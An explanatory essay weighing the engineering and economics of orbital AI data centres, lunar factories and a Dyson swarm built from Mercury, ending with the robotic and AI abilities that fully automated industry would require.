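Sunlight carries 1,361 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, compared with about 1,000 on the ground at noon on a clear day. A satellite can stay in sunlight about 95 per cent of the time by orbiting above the line between the Earth's day and night sides. On the ground, night, cloud and low sun cut the average output of a well-placed solar plant to about 28 to 32 per cent of its rated maximum. The same panel therefore yields 4 to 4.6 times as much energy in orbit.

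Google estimates that a solar panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, according to BestMediaInfo's *Google outlines ‘Project Suncatcher’, a space-based AI data centre plan*. That ratio fits a place that gets about 1,400 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year, well below what a desert gets. Not every Starmind satellite would gain this much. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* notes that some would fly in orbits tilted only 30 degrees from the equator and would pass through the Earth's shadow each time around.

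Avoiding batteries saves more money than the stronger sunlight does. Forethought estimates that a solar plant on the ground costs about $20,300 for each kilowatt it supplies around the clock, and $14,000 of that pays for batteries. A plant with gas turbines as backup costs about $5,600. For panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, the cost in orbit is

**cost per kilowatt = $1,198 + 17.56 kg × launch price per kg**

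Orbital power therefore matches the gas-backed plant on cost at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and the all-solar plant at about $1,090. If battery prices fell from $175 to $50 per kilowatt-hour, the launch price needed to match the all-solar plant would drop to about $520. Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram.

### Getting rid of heat

A satellite has no air to carry heat away, so it has to radiate all of it as infrared light. For each side of a radiator,

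**watts per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × T^4**

where T is the temperature in kelvin and emissivity measures how well the surface radiates (0.92 for a suitable white paint). Allowing for absorbed sunlight, Forethought calculates that a two-sided radiator sheds 633 watts per square metre at 20 °C, 866 at 40 °C and 1,485 at 80 °C.

A Starlink panel generates only about 200 watts per square metre, so radiators at 40 °C need about a quarter of the panels' area. Cooling is therefore probably not the fatal flaw in these plans that it is often described as. *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) cites a similar radiator area of 13,000 square feet, or about 1,200 square metres, per megawatt.

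By either figure, a Starmind satellite needs about 200 square metres of radiator. New Atlas reports that the design has only 110, which would be enough only if the radiators ran at around 80 °C, but Forethought expects the chips to limit the coolant to between 40 and 60 °C. SpaceX could add the missing 90 square metres, but that would add 200 to 300 kilograms to each satellite, and nobody has yet flown such light radiators at this scale.

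### Chips that nobody can repair

Radiation damages chips gradually and flips individual bits in their memory. At an altitude of 550 kilometres, a chip behind 10 millimetres of aluminium receives about 750 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) in five years. Google tested one of its chips in a proton beam and found the first memory faults at 2,000 rad but no permanent failure up to 15,000. Error-correcting codes fix nearly all the flipped bits.

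The safety margin shrinks quickly with altitude. At 800 kilometres the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year, so the same memory faults could appear within one or two years. Starmind's licence allows altitudes of up to 1,002 kilometres.

Ordinary chip failures may matter more. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, based on failures in a large cluster run by Meta. Technicians can replace failed chips on the ground, but without repairs in orbit the satellites would lose 38 per cent of their computing power in five years, and the panels and radiators that served those chips would go to waste. Cheap silicon solar cells also lose about 8 per cent of their output a year in orbit, so the panels have to start out 50 per cent larger than the satellite needs.

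Satellites' short lives also limit the size of the fleet. If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts a year and each satellite lasted five years, the working total would level off at about 400 gigawatts, and every launch after that would replace old satellites. A complete Starmind would need 200,000 new satellites a year to stay the same size.

### How much SpaceX would have to launch

SpaceX told investors that it aims to launch up to 100 gigawatts of computing a year, on satellites that carry more than 100 kilowatts per tonne. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, that would mean launching a million tonnes a year. Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, would have to make 10,000 flights a year with 100 tonnes each, or one every 53 minutes. With 200 tonnes each, it would have to make 5,000.

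Adding 100 gigawatts a year would take about 570,000 satellites of 175 kilowatts each, so SpaceX would use up its licence for a million satellites in 21 months. The supply of solar panels wouldn't be the obstacle, because the satellites would need about 140 gigawatts of panels a year, less than a fifth of what the world's factories made in 2025.

SpaceX launched 1,210 tonnes in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025, according to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. That was more than 80 per cent of all mass put into orbit worldwide. Over those years, SpaceX's annual launch mass grew at a rate that doubles it every 2.3 years. Reaching a million tonnes a year, about 450 times the 2025 figure, would take nearly nine doublings, or until about 2045 at that pace.

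Mathur's *Data centres in space?* reports that Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, suggested that deploying Starmind could take centuries. At the 2025 rate, launching the 1.75 million tonnes would take nearly 800 years. If launch mass kept doubling every 2.3 years, it would take until 2043 or 2044, even with no other cargo and no replacements. Meeting the 2040 deadline therefore requires faster growth than SpaceX has achieved so far.

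That growth depends on Starship. The current version first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on Starship's fourteenth flight, and released 26 Starlink satellites. After the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught the upper stage with its launch tower for the first time but lost the booster. Starship hasn't yet carried a full 100 tonnes, and SpaceX hasn't yet flown the same ship again soon after landing. SpaceX's existing rockets have had setbacks too. Saxena reports that Falcon 9 launches from Florida paused for at least six weeks in the autumn.

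If each ship flew once a day, 27 ships could make about 10,000 flights a year. If each flew every six days, SpaceX would need about 164. It would also have to replace ships as they wore out. If each lasted 25 flights, SpaceX would have to build 400 a year, more than its eventual goal of about 365. If each lasted 100 flights, it would have to build 100 a year.

US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough to launch about 1.5 to 3 gigawatts at SpaceX's figure for power per tonne. Forethought estimates only half a gigawatt because it assumes much heavier satellites for the same power. One of its scenarios uses 1,095 launches for 4 gigawatts, or 24 kilowatts per tonne. The table shows how much the assumed power per tonne changes the results.

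| Computing power per tonne | Mass for 100 gigawatts | Flights with 100 tonnes | Flights with 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 kilowatts | 4.2 million tonnes | 42,000 | 21,000 |
| 50 kilowatts | 2 million tonnes | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 kilowatts | 1 million tonnes | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 kilowatts | 0.5 million tonnes | 5,000 | 2,500 |

SpaceX's figure of 100 kilowatts per tonne looks very hard to achieve. At that ratio, a Starmind satellite could weigh only 1.75 tonnes in total. Panels like Starlink's, which produce 91 watts per kilogram, would alone weigh 2.7 tonnes. The lightest panels that Forethought considers would weigh 1.3 tonnes, and 200 square metres of the lightest radiators it considers would weigh nearly half a tonne, which leaves nothing for the chips. If SpaceX means peak power, the satellite could weigh 2.5 tonnes, leaving about 700 kilograms for chips, frame, engines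 and lasers. That might be possible, but only if every part were far lighter than anything SpaceX flies today.

Fuel is a smaller problem. A Starship flight uses about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, including roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane. If the flight carries 150 tonnes of cargo, the fuel's energy is about 330 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. A satellite that produces 100 kilowatts per tonne would generate that much energy in five or six weeks, and one that produces 24 kilowatts per tonne would take about five months. The energy in the fuel therefore wouldn't prevent the fleet from doubling every year.

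### What it would cost

Forethought estimates that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX about $475 per kilogram if it threw away the whole rocket every time, assuming each rocket costs $90 million to build. Reusing only the booster ten times would cut this to $228, reusing both stages ten times to $93, and reusing both 25 times to $51. Fuel and ground operations would keep the cost from falling below about $13. Falcon boosters typically fly about 15 times, but Falcon upper stages never return, so SpaceX has little experience reusing upper stages, which is harder than reusing boosters.

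Forethought also compares the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre over five years, including $25.6 billion of chips in every case:

| Location | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

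Computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram. Even at $50 it would save less than a fifth, because the chips cost the same everywhere. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter computing equipment. The launch cost per kilowatt is the mass per kilowatt times the price per kilogram, so if SpaceX reached 100 kilowatts per tonne, it could pay about four times as much per kilogram as Forethought assumes for the same launch cost per kilowatt.

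Google's researchers think orbital data centres could become competitive around 2035 if launches cost $200 per kilogram, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. That is close to Forethought's $250 because both figures come from comparing only energy costs. The Vanguard USA reports that Google's researchers expect Starship to need about 1,800 flights before its costs fall as those of SpaceX's earlier rockets did. The bank BNP Paribas puts the threshold at $300 but doesn't consider orbital data centres viable in the near to medium term, Parameter reports.

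Consultants also disagree. BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground, and doubts that it will ever compete on cost. Bain & Company thinks orbital data centres could begin to scale in the early 2030s.

Some of the gap comes from what each comparison includes. A calculator by the engineer Andrew McCalip, described by Lifeboat Foundation, gives $42.4 billion for a gigawatt in orbit, almost three times his figure of about $15 billion on the ground. The ground figure is too low to include the chips. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion to both sides would reduce the ratio to about 1.7. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* also leaves out the computers, giving $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground.

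Forethought expects little of the world's computing to be in orbit before 2030, but perhaps most of the new capacity to be there later in the 2030s. This forecast is plausible if Starship's upper stage proves as reusable as Falcon's booster. SpaceX warned investors that its orbital and lunar plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

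Chips could hold back growth even if launches became cheap. At the price Forethought uses, 100 gigawatts of chips would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. SpaceX, Tesla and Intel plan a joint chip factory called Terafab. Its long-term target is a terawatt of computing hardware a year, but ekavc's summary gives no date for reaching it.

### When rockets from Earth stop being enough

SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) briefly describes a plan to land people on the Moon by the late 2020s, set up a base and later build factories there for AI satellites. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches cargo off the surface without rocket fuel, would help raise output to "terawatts annually". SpaceX doesn't say when it would build the factories or the mass driver, how large the first factory would be, or what share of its own parts the factory would make.

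Musk has a personal reason to aim even higher. *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026) describes a share award worth about $154 billion that depends partly on orbital data centres delivering 100 terawatts of computing a year. If this means launching 100 terawatts of new capacity every year, each year's satellites would weigh a billion tonnes, and Starship would need at least 5 million flights a year to launch them. Those flights would burn more methane than all the natural gas the world now produces, so the target could be met only with production in space.

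It is less certain that a terawatt a year could be launched. That would take 10 million tonnes and 50,000 to 100,000 flights a year, or up to 274 a day. Pollution might limit growth before it reaches that rate. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide, which may damage the ozone layer. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts in orbit would produce 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide as the satellite networks now planned. A terawatt a year would mean about 4 terawatts in orbit, 40 times that capacity.

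Throwing cargo off the Moon takes far less energy than launching it from Earth. Cargo must reach 2.4 kilometres per second to escape the Moon, which takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, less than a hundredth of the energy in the fuel Starship burns per kilogram of cargo. A perfectly efficient mass driver could throw 10 million tonnes a year with about 0.9 gigawatts. Its track would be about 3 kilometres long if it accelerated cargo at 100 times Earth's gravity, which the folded satellites would have to survive, or nearly 30 kilometres long at 10 times Earth's gravity.

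The chips would still come from Earth at first. If they and other imported parts made up a fifth of each satellite's mass, building a terawatt of satellites a year would require 2 million tonnes of imports. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing a kilogram on the Moon means launching four into low Earth orbit, so sending those parts to a lunar factory would mean launching 8 million tonnes, almost as much as launching complete satellites from Earth. It would make more sense to make the panels, frames and radiators on the Moon and have robots add the chips in orbit.

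The lunar industry would also have to grow enormously. In Metzger and colleagues' model, machines can make at most twice their own weight in a year, so making 10 million tonnes of satellites a year would take at least 5 million tonnes of machinery. Their faster case reaches 40,000 tonnes of machinery after 20 years. Seven more doublings at the same pace would bring it to about 5 million tonnes after 31 years. If launches from Earth kept growing at their recent pace, they would reach 10 million tonnes a year in about 28 years.

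By this rough comparison, lunar factories wouldn't get SpaceX to its first terawatt a year any sooner. Their advantage would come in the next tenfold increase, which would take the lunar industry a little over five years. Reaching the same level from Earth would require 1,400 to 2,700 Starship flights a day.

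## Taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm

The Sun gives out nearly four trillion times the 100 terawatts in Musk's share award. A Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture much of that power. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that automated machines could take all of Mercury apart to build one in 31 years.

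Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. They calculated that sending self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the Sun's output, and proposed the swarm as a way to collect that energy. The 31 years start only once machines can do any task people can, which they regard as plausible within the next few millennia.

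### How the swarm powers its own construction

Collectors beam power to Mercury, where it runs mines and mass drivers. The mass drivers throw material into space, factories there turn it into more collectors, and these send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg make the following assumptions:

- Half of Mercury's 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms is suitable for collectors. Spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, that gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.
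- A third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.
- The process starts with 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.

They publish their result as graphs, without an equation, but the first steps follow from the assumptions:

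1. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels supply 3 gigawatts.
2. A tenth of that lifts 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 billion kilograms in five years.
3. Half of this material is suitable, which is enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors.

In general, with area in square kilometres:

**new collectors per year = 135 × collectors at work five years earlier**

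| Year | Collectors at work (square kilometres) | Power supplied (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 670 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 15 | 230,000 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 20 | 52 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| 25 | 9 billion | 2.7 × 10^19 |
| 30 | 1.3 trillion | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 35 | 170 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |

By this equation, the last of Mercury is launched in about year 35, four years later than in the published result. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation must be slightly more favourable somewhere, but the pattern is the same. Power rises in five-year steps that gradually smooth out, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years. Less than 1 per cent of the collectors are working when the launches end, because of the five-year wait.

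### Five years is not the doubling time

The swarm's power doubles much faster than once per five-year turnaround. The first batch of collectors multiplies it by about 670, and each later five-year period multiplies it by about 130, which is a doubling every eight or nine months. Covering the whole sphere takes 42 million billion square kilometres of collectors, or 55 doublings from 1 square kilometre. Doubling every five years would allow only six doublings in 31 years, producing 64 square kilometres.

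Growth can be this fast because a collector pays back its energy in only 2.7 days. Almost all of the delay comes from the turnaround, so the lag formula shows how much a shorter one would help:

| Turnaround | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 39 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 11 years |
| 4 months | 1 month | 4.6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 1.8 years |

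In online discussions of the paper, one commenter argued that with a one-month doubling time, a seed of a billion kilograms could grow to Mercury's mass in about four years. The arithmetic is right, because Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10^14 times the seed's, and growing that much takes 48 doublings, or 48 months. The Sun could also supply the energy, since lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun puts out in 79 minutes.

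The one-month figure is much harder to defend. The mines, mass drivers and factories would have to double every month along with the collectors, and Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions don't include the mass or energy of that equipment. In Metzger and colleagues' lunar model, an industry at most triples in a year. At that rate, the same seed would take 30 years to grow to Mercury's mass.

### Why Mercury would overheat

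Some of the power sent to Mercury would turn into heat there, and the planet, like a satellite, could lose that heat only by radiating it. The blogger thequantummilkman applies the same radiation law in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. If Mercury received the Sun's entire output and turned it all into heat, its surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, Mercury never receives that much power, because most of the collectors start operating after the launches end. The 5 × 10^23 watts in year 35 is about a thousandth of the Sun's output, but it would heat Mercury's surface to about 18,000 kelvin, three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin, and the most heat-resistant material that thequantummilkman found melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

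At 1,000 kelvin, Mercury's surface radiates 4.2 × 10^18 watts. The time needed to remove the planet is then

**time = heat left on Mercury / power radiated by its surface**

The table gives the result for different amounts of waste heat and different surface temperatures. In the first row, all the energy in Armstrong and Sandberg's budget that isn't used for lifting counts as heat on the planet.

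| Heat left on Mercury per joule of lifting | At 1,000 kelvin | At 2,000 kelvin | At 3,000 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 joules | 120,000 years | 7,600 years | 1,500 years |
| 1 joule | 13,000 years | 840 years | 170 years |
| 0.1 joules | 1,300 years | 84 years | 17 years |
| 0.01 joules | 130 years | 8 years | 1.7 years |

These times are slightly too short because they assume the surface doesn't shrink. As the planet gets smaller, each kilogram takes less energy to lift, but the surface also radiates less heat. The two effects cancel, so the launchers can remove the same mass every year. With 10 per cent waste at 1,000 kelvin, that is 1.5 × 10^20 kilograms a year, and removing the whole planet takes about 2,200 years.

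The objection therefore rules out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years by the method Armstrong and Sandberg describe, unless nearly all the waste heat goes somewhere else, but it still allows the early growth. In the case shown in the first row, the surface would reach 1,000 kelvin in about year 23. By then the industry would have launched only about four millionths of Mercury, but collectors made from that material would supply 5 × 10^20 watts, about 26 million times the power the world uses now.

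### Keeping the heat off the planet

The simplest remedy is to launch raw rock and process it in orbit, where radiators can be as large as necessary. Only mining, receiving power and launching would then heat the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg already propose doing some of the processing in orbit.

More efficient launchers would also help. Armstrong and Sandberg note that electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory be almost 100 per cent efficient. But the coils would have to be kept very cold on a surface that has to be hot to radiate enough heat. Refrigerators could do this, though they would add heat of their own.

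Receiving the power without waste is probably harder. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) gives efficiencies of 85 to 92 per cent for turning a microwave beam back into electricity. Even with a perfect launcher, the receivers would leave 0.09 to 0.18 joules of heat on Mercury for each joule used for lifting. The 130-year case would need receivers that waste several times less power, or receivers held above the planet.

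If engineers could reduce waste heat to 1 per cent, they might avoid the limit by sending the heat away with the cargo. Each kilogram launched would have to carry 0.09 megajoules of heat, which would warm it by about 180 degrees. At 10 per cent waste, the cargo would warm by about 1,800 degrees and probably melt.

Storing the heat in the planet is less promising. Mercury could absorb a lot of heat if the heat spread evenly through it, but heat travels only about 25 metres into rock in ten years. The deeper layers are also already hot, and Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as an unsolved problem.

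thequantummilkman suggests two ways to move the heat off the surface. One is an orbital ring, a fast-moving band around the planet that could hold up platforms and radiators. To remove Mercury in four years with 10 per cent waste, the radiators would need about 340 times the area of its present surface at 1,000 kelvin. The other is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and catch it in a heavy metal scoop passing at orbital speed. About half the energy would turn into heat, but in the scoop, which could cool down in space. Nobody has calculated how large a scoop would have to be to survive the collision, or how soon it could make another pass.

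### How much of Mercury a thin swarm needs

Armstrong and Sandberg divide half of Mercury's mass by the area to be covered and get 3.92 kilograms per square metre, a figure they call "ample". A swarm could use lighter collectors. The structure they consider most likely is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. In iron, the film would weigh about 8 grams per square metre.

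The table assumes that half of the launched material is suitable, that 10 per cent of the lifting energy becomes heat on Mercury, and that its surface stays at 1,000 kelvin. Each swarm has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres.

| Collector mass per square metre | Total mass of collectors (kilograms) | Share of Mercury launched | Shortest launch time allowed by heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.92 kilograms | 1.7 × 10^23 | 100% | 2,200 years |
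| 100 grams | 4.2 × 10^21 | 2.6% | 57 years |
| 10 grams | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.26% | 6 years |
| 0.8 grams | 3.4 × 10^19 | 0.02% | 5 to 6 months |

At 100 grams per square metre, the collectors would weigh as much as Binder's plastic solar film. The bottom row is close to a physical limit set by the pressure of sunlight, which would blow a light-absorbing sheet away from the Sun if it weighed less than about 0.8 grams per square metre. The limit for a perfect mirror is twice as high, because reflected light pushes twice as hard.

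Thinner collectors are the best answer to the heat objection because they reduce both the heat and the launch energy. With 10-gram collectors, an industry that started with a billion kilograms and doubled every month would reach the heat limit after 34 months. Launching the rest of the material at a constant rate would take another five to six years. The swarm would be ready in about eight and a half years, compared with 2,200 years for heavy collectors.

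But the 10 grams would have to include everything needed to turn sunlight into power and beam it to Mercury. A mirror can be that light, but the engines, solar cells and transmitters at its focus will weigh more per square metre of their own area. If a mirror concentrated sunlight a thousandfold, equipment weighing 10 kilograms per square metre at the focus would use up all 10 grams.

Published masses for complete swarms are usually much higher. The educational video channel Kurzgesagt uses about 10^23 kilograms, or 2.7 kilograms per square metre, for a swarm slightly closer to the Sun than Mercury. It concludes that builders would have to take most of a planet apart, but this depends on how heavy it assumes the collectors are.

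The swarm would need somewhat more mass because its collectors would shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers collectors that regularly pass in front of one another without colliding. If their orbits were random, collectors with the same total area as the sphere would catch only 63 per cent of the sunlight. Catching 90 per cent would take 2.3 times that area.

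Better-organised orbits could reduce shading and collisions. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes so they don't cross. This would work only for very light reflectors, because sunlight would have to hold them out of their natural orbits.

### Mining asteroids instead

Small bodies have far more surface area per kilogram than a planet, so they can radiate heat more easily. They also have weaker gravity, which makes it easier to lift material off them. For bodies of the same density, the energy needed per kilogram rises with the square of the radius, so an asteroid a tenth as wide as Mercury would require a hundredth as much.

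Total mass limits what asteroids could supply. The main belt weighs about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1 per cent of Mercury. If half were suitable, it would provide 28 grams per square metre for a swarm at Mercury's distance, enough for thin collectors but not heavy ones. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that a shell a millimetre thick made from the belt could have a radius of at most 0.09 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At that distance, it would reach 1,000 kelvin.

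Distance is the other drawback. Sunlight in the belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so miners there would need much larger collectors or power beamed from closer to the Sun. Coasting from the belt to Mercury's orbit takes about a year, which would lengthen the turnaround time. A sensible plan might therefore start on Mercury and move to the asteroids when Mercury gets too hot, as thequantummilkman proposes.

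### Mirrors around Mars and a shell made from Jupiter

Smith designs a far smaller swarm but still estimates that it would take about fifty years to build. In this design, 5.5 billion mirrored satellites orbit Mars and reflect sunlight to power stations on the ground, which beam 18.5 terawatts to Earth, enough to match the world's energy use in 2019. Each satellite weighs about 290 kilograms, so the swarm weighs 1.6 billion tonnes, far less than a billionth of Mercury's mass.

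Smith prefers Mars because spacecraft reach it more easily and because people could work there. Mercury's daytime temperature of 449 °C would also be hard on machinery. But Mars gets much less sunlight. Building and launching one satellite takes an estimated 10^12 joules. At the efficiencies Smith assumes, each mirror supplies about 18 kilowatts of electricity on Mars, so it takes about 1.8 years to supply that much energy.

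This long payback time explains most of the result. Growing from one satellite to 5.5 billion takes 32 doublings. If 90 per cent of the power goes into expansion, each doubling takes about 16 months and the total is 44 years, close to the 47 years in Smith's simulation. In the simulation, growth takes 60 years if 70 per cent of the power goes into expansion and 83 years if 50 per cent does. Setting up the first equipment adds about four years.

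Launching can be an even tighter limit. In Smith's first simulation, a single mass driver launches one satellite every five seconds, or 6.3 million a year, and would need nearly 900 years to finish the swarm. The 47-year result assumes that one more mass driver is added every year.

Two errors affect these times in opposite directions. The satellites spend half of each orbit behind Mars, which halves their output, but the satellite count leaves this out. Smith also places Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, instead of 1.52, and so underestimates the sunlight there by a third. Correcting both errors gives about 7 billion satellites and roughly 60 years of growth at 90 per cent reinvestment.

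Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors take about 1/240 as long as Smith's mirrors to produce the energy used to build and launch them. They receive 23 times as much sunlight, convert it more than twice as efficiently and need less than a quarter as much energy per square metre to build and launch. Their far larger swarm can therefore be finished sooner, despite its five-year turnaround.

Smith's launchers also show how much equipment the Mercury plan leaves out. Each is 10 kilometres long and launches 58 kilograms a second. Launching half of Mercury in four years would take about 22 trillion of them, or one for every three square metres of the planet's surface. The plan would need far more powerful launchers or a much lighter swarm.

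Taking Jupiter apart would be a much larger job. In 1960, Freeman Dyson imagined using its material to build a shell two or three metres thick. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts the shell's mass at 2 × 10^27 kilograms, 6,000 times Mercury's. Lifting that much material out of Jupiter's gravity would take the Sun's entire energy output for more than 150 years, however fast the machines could copy themselves.

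Shubov, whose factories need people to run them, thinks a fully robotic self-copying factory might come only in the very distant future, after people have built a Dyson sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable depends on having such a factory at the start.

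## What AI and robots would have to be able to do

The other designs fall between Shubov's factories, which people run, and Armstrong and Sandberg's fully automatic ones.

| Case | What controls the machines | What people still do | New technology needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxons | Fixed rules in each machine | Monitor and reprogram | Soil chemistry, chipmaking from soil |
| Shubov's guided factory | People | Run the whole factory | Industrial machines adapted to space |
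| Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry | People on Earth, later robots that learn | Operate the robots, then supervise them | Chipmaking on the Moon |
| Denain and Rivière's robot boom | Robots that can do most manual work | Manage, build and staff the factories | Much more capable robots |
| Binder's economy with 2017 methods | AGI | Nothing | Robot bodies for every job |
| Binder's solar power system | AGI | Nothing | Thin panels, very light factories |
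| Davidson and Hadshar's later stages | AI as good as the best human experts | Nothing | Better robots, then nanotechnology |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan | Machines that can do any human task | Nothing | Self-copying factories in space |

Robots that follow fixed rules can handle only the events their designers foresaw. People operating robots remotely can handle surprises, but a factory that doubles in size needs twice as many operators. Most of the fast estimates therefore assume AGI or something more capable.

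### Four different abilities

Running a gearbox factory without people would take four abilities, and an AI could have some of them without the others:

- **Planning and management:** ordering steel, scheduling the machines and deciding when to build a second factory.
- **Skilled control:** fitting a gear into its housing without scratching it.
- **Fault-finding and repair:** working out why a grinder leaves marks, then replacing its worn bearing.
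- **Research:** inventing a gear that needs less steel or a faster way to harden it.

Planning alone could produce much of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI directing human workers, because people would still do the physical work. An industry needs the first three abilities to keep doubling without people. Research matters when the design doesn't exist yet, or when growth is supposed to accelerate.

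In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder estimates how much of each kind of work the automated economy he describes would involve. He splits the occupations it needs into tasks, using the US database O*NET, and weights each task by the number of people who do it. The last three rows below combine his share for manual work with his figures for where that work takes place.

| Kind of work | Share of labour |
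|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | 53% |
| Driving vehicles and operating machines | 6% |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% |
| Manual work in factories | about 17% |
| Manual work outdoors | about 11% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 6% |

More than half of the work doesn't require a body. But the shares measure how many people do a task, not how hard it is to automate or what happens if nobody does it. For example, a factory that can't replace a bearing will eventually stop, even if an AI handles its paperwork well.

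For a while, people could do the tasks that machines can't, as in the example where they still do one task in twenty. Binder guesses that a few per cent of tasks could not be automated if companies had to automate everything today. If people had to do 3 per cent of tasks, the present workforce would be enough for industry to double five times, but a thousandfold expansion would require reducing that share to 0.1 per cent.

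### From remote jobs to robots

Binder defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every remote job, and argues that such an AI could also operate robots. People already do skilled physical work from a distance. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. They have also performed surgery remotely and built underwater structures with remotely controlled submersibles. The machines were capable enough, but each needed a human operator, so remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

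According to this argument, remote jobs already require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. A person operating an unfamiliar machine is usually passable within hours and proficient within months. An AI with the same abilities should be able to do this too, and developers could then copy its skill to every other robot.

Large AI models are too slow to control fast movements directly. Physical Intelligence's π0, Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix therefore combine high-level reasoning with fast low-level control. Many hand movements last only a second or two, so robots can practise them a vast number of times, either with a fleet of arms or in a simulator.

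Part of this argument is true by definition. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can operate robots. But the AI that takes over office work may not be that general. Binder accepts that an AI could master programming and paperwork without being able to run machines, but thinks this is unlikely.

The history of remote control is stronger evidence because it shows that machine bodies can already do much skilled work, though not that they can do it quickly. At a quarter of the speed Binder assumes, a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in about six months instead of six weeks, which is still fast. The greater cost is that slow robots would leave the expensive machines around them idle.

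### Touch, reliability and training data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn human dexterity because dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and most robot hands have almost none. Binder replies that people whose fingertips are numb become clumsy but can still pick up a full glass. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. These examples show that a capable mind can do many tasks with a crude hand, but not that it can do all of them.

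Factories can also avoid some tasks that need touch. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* classed delicate work, such as starting a screw on the correct threads, as still in research in 2025. But automatic screwdriving stations already detect crossed threads by measuring resistance, though a person usually positions the parts. Cables are harder to avoid. Machines can cut, strip, splice and tape wires, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness for a car or an aircraft.

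Reliability is a separate problem. Suppose a robot performs one action every ten seconds, day and night, and needs five minutes to recover from each failure:

| Actions that succeed | Failures per day | Time lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 9 | 43 minutes |
| 99% | 86 | 7 hours |
| 95% | 432 | More than the whole day |

Binder thinks a 99.9 per cent success rate is good enough if an AI notices the failures and corrects them. This is clearly right for one robot, but a billion such robots would fail 8.6 billion times a day. If one failure in ten thousand needed a person, people would have to deal with about 860,000 failures a day. The AI's ability to recover from failures therefore matters as much as the robot's success rate.

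Robots also have much less training data than language models. The scenario essay *Android Dreams* puts the largest dataset of robot actions at less than 0.01 per cent of a leading language model's training data. It adds that the real world is too slow for robots to practise billions of times, but that depends on how many robots there are. A thousand arms each trying one grasp every ten seconds would make a billion attempts in 116 days, while a million arms would take less than three hours.

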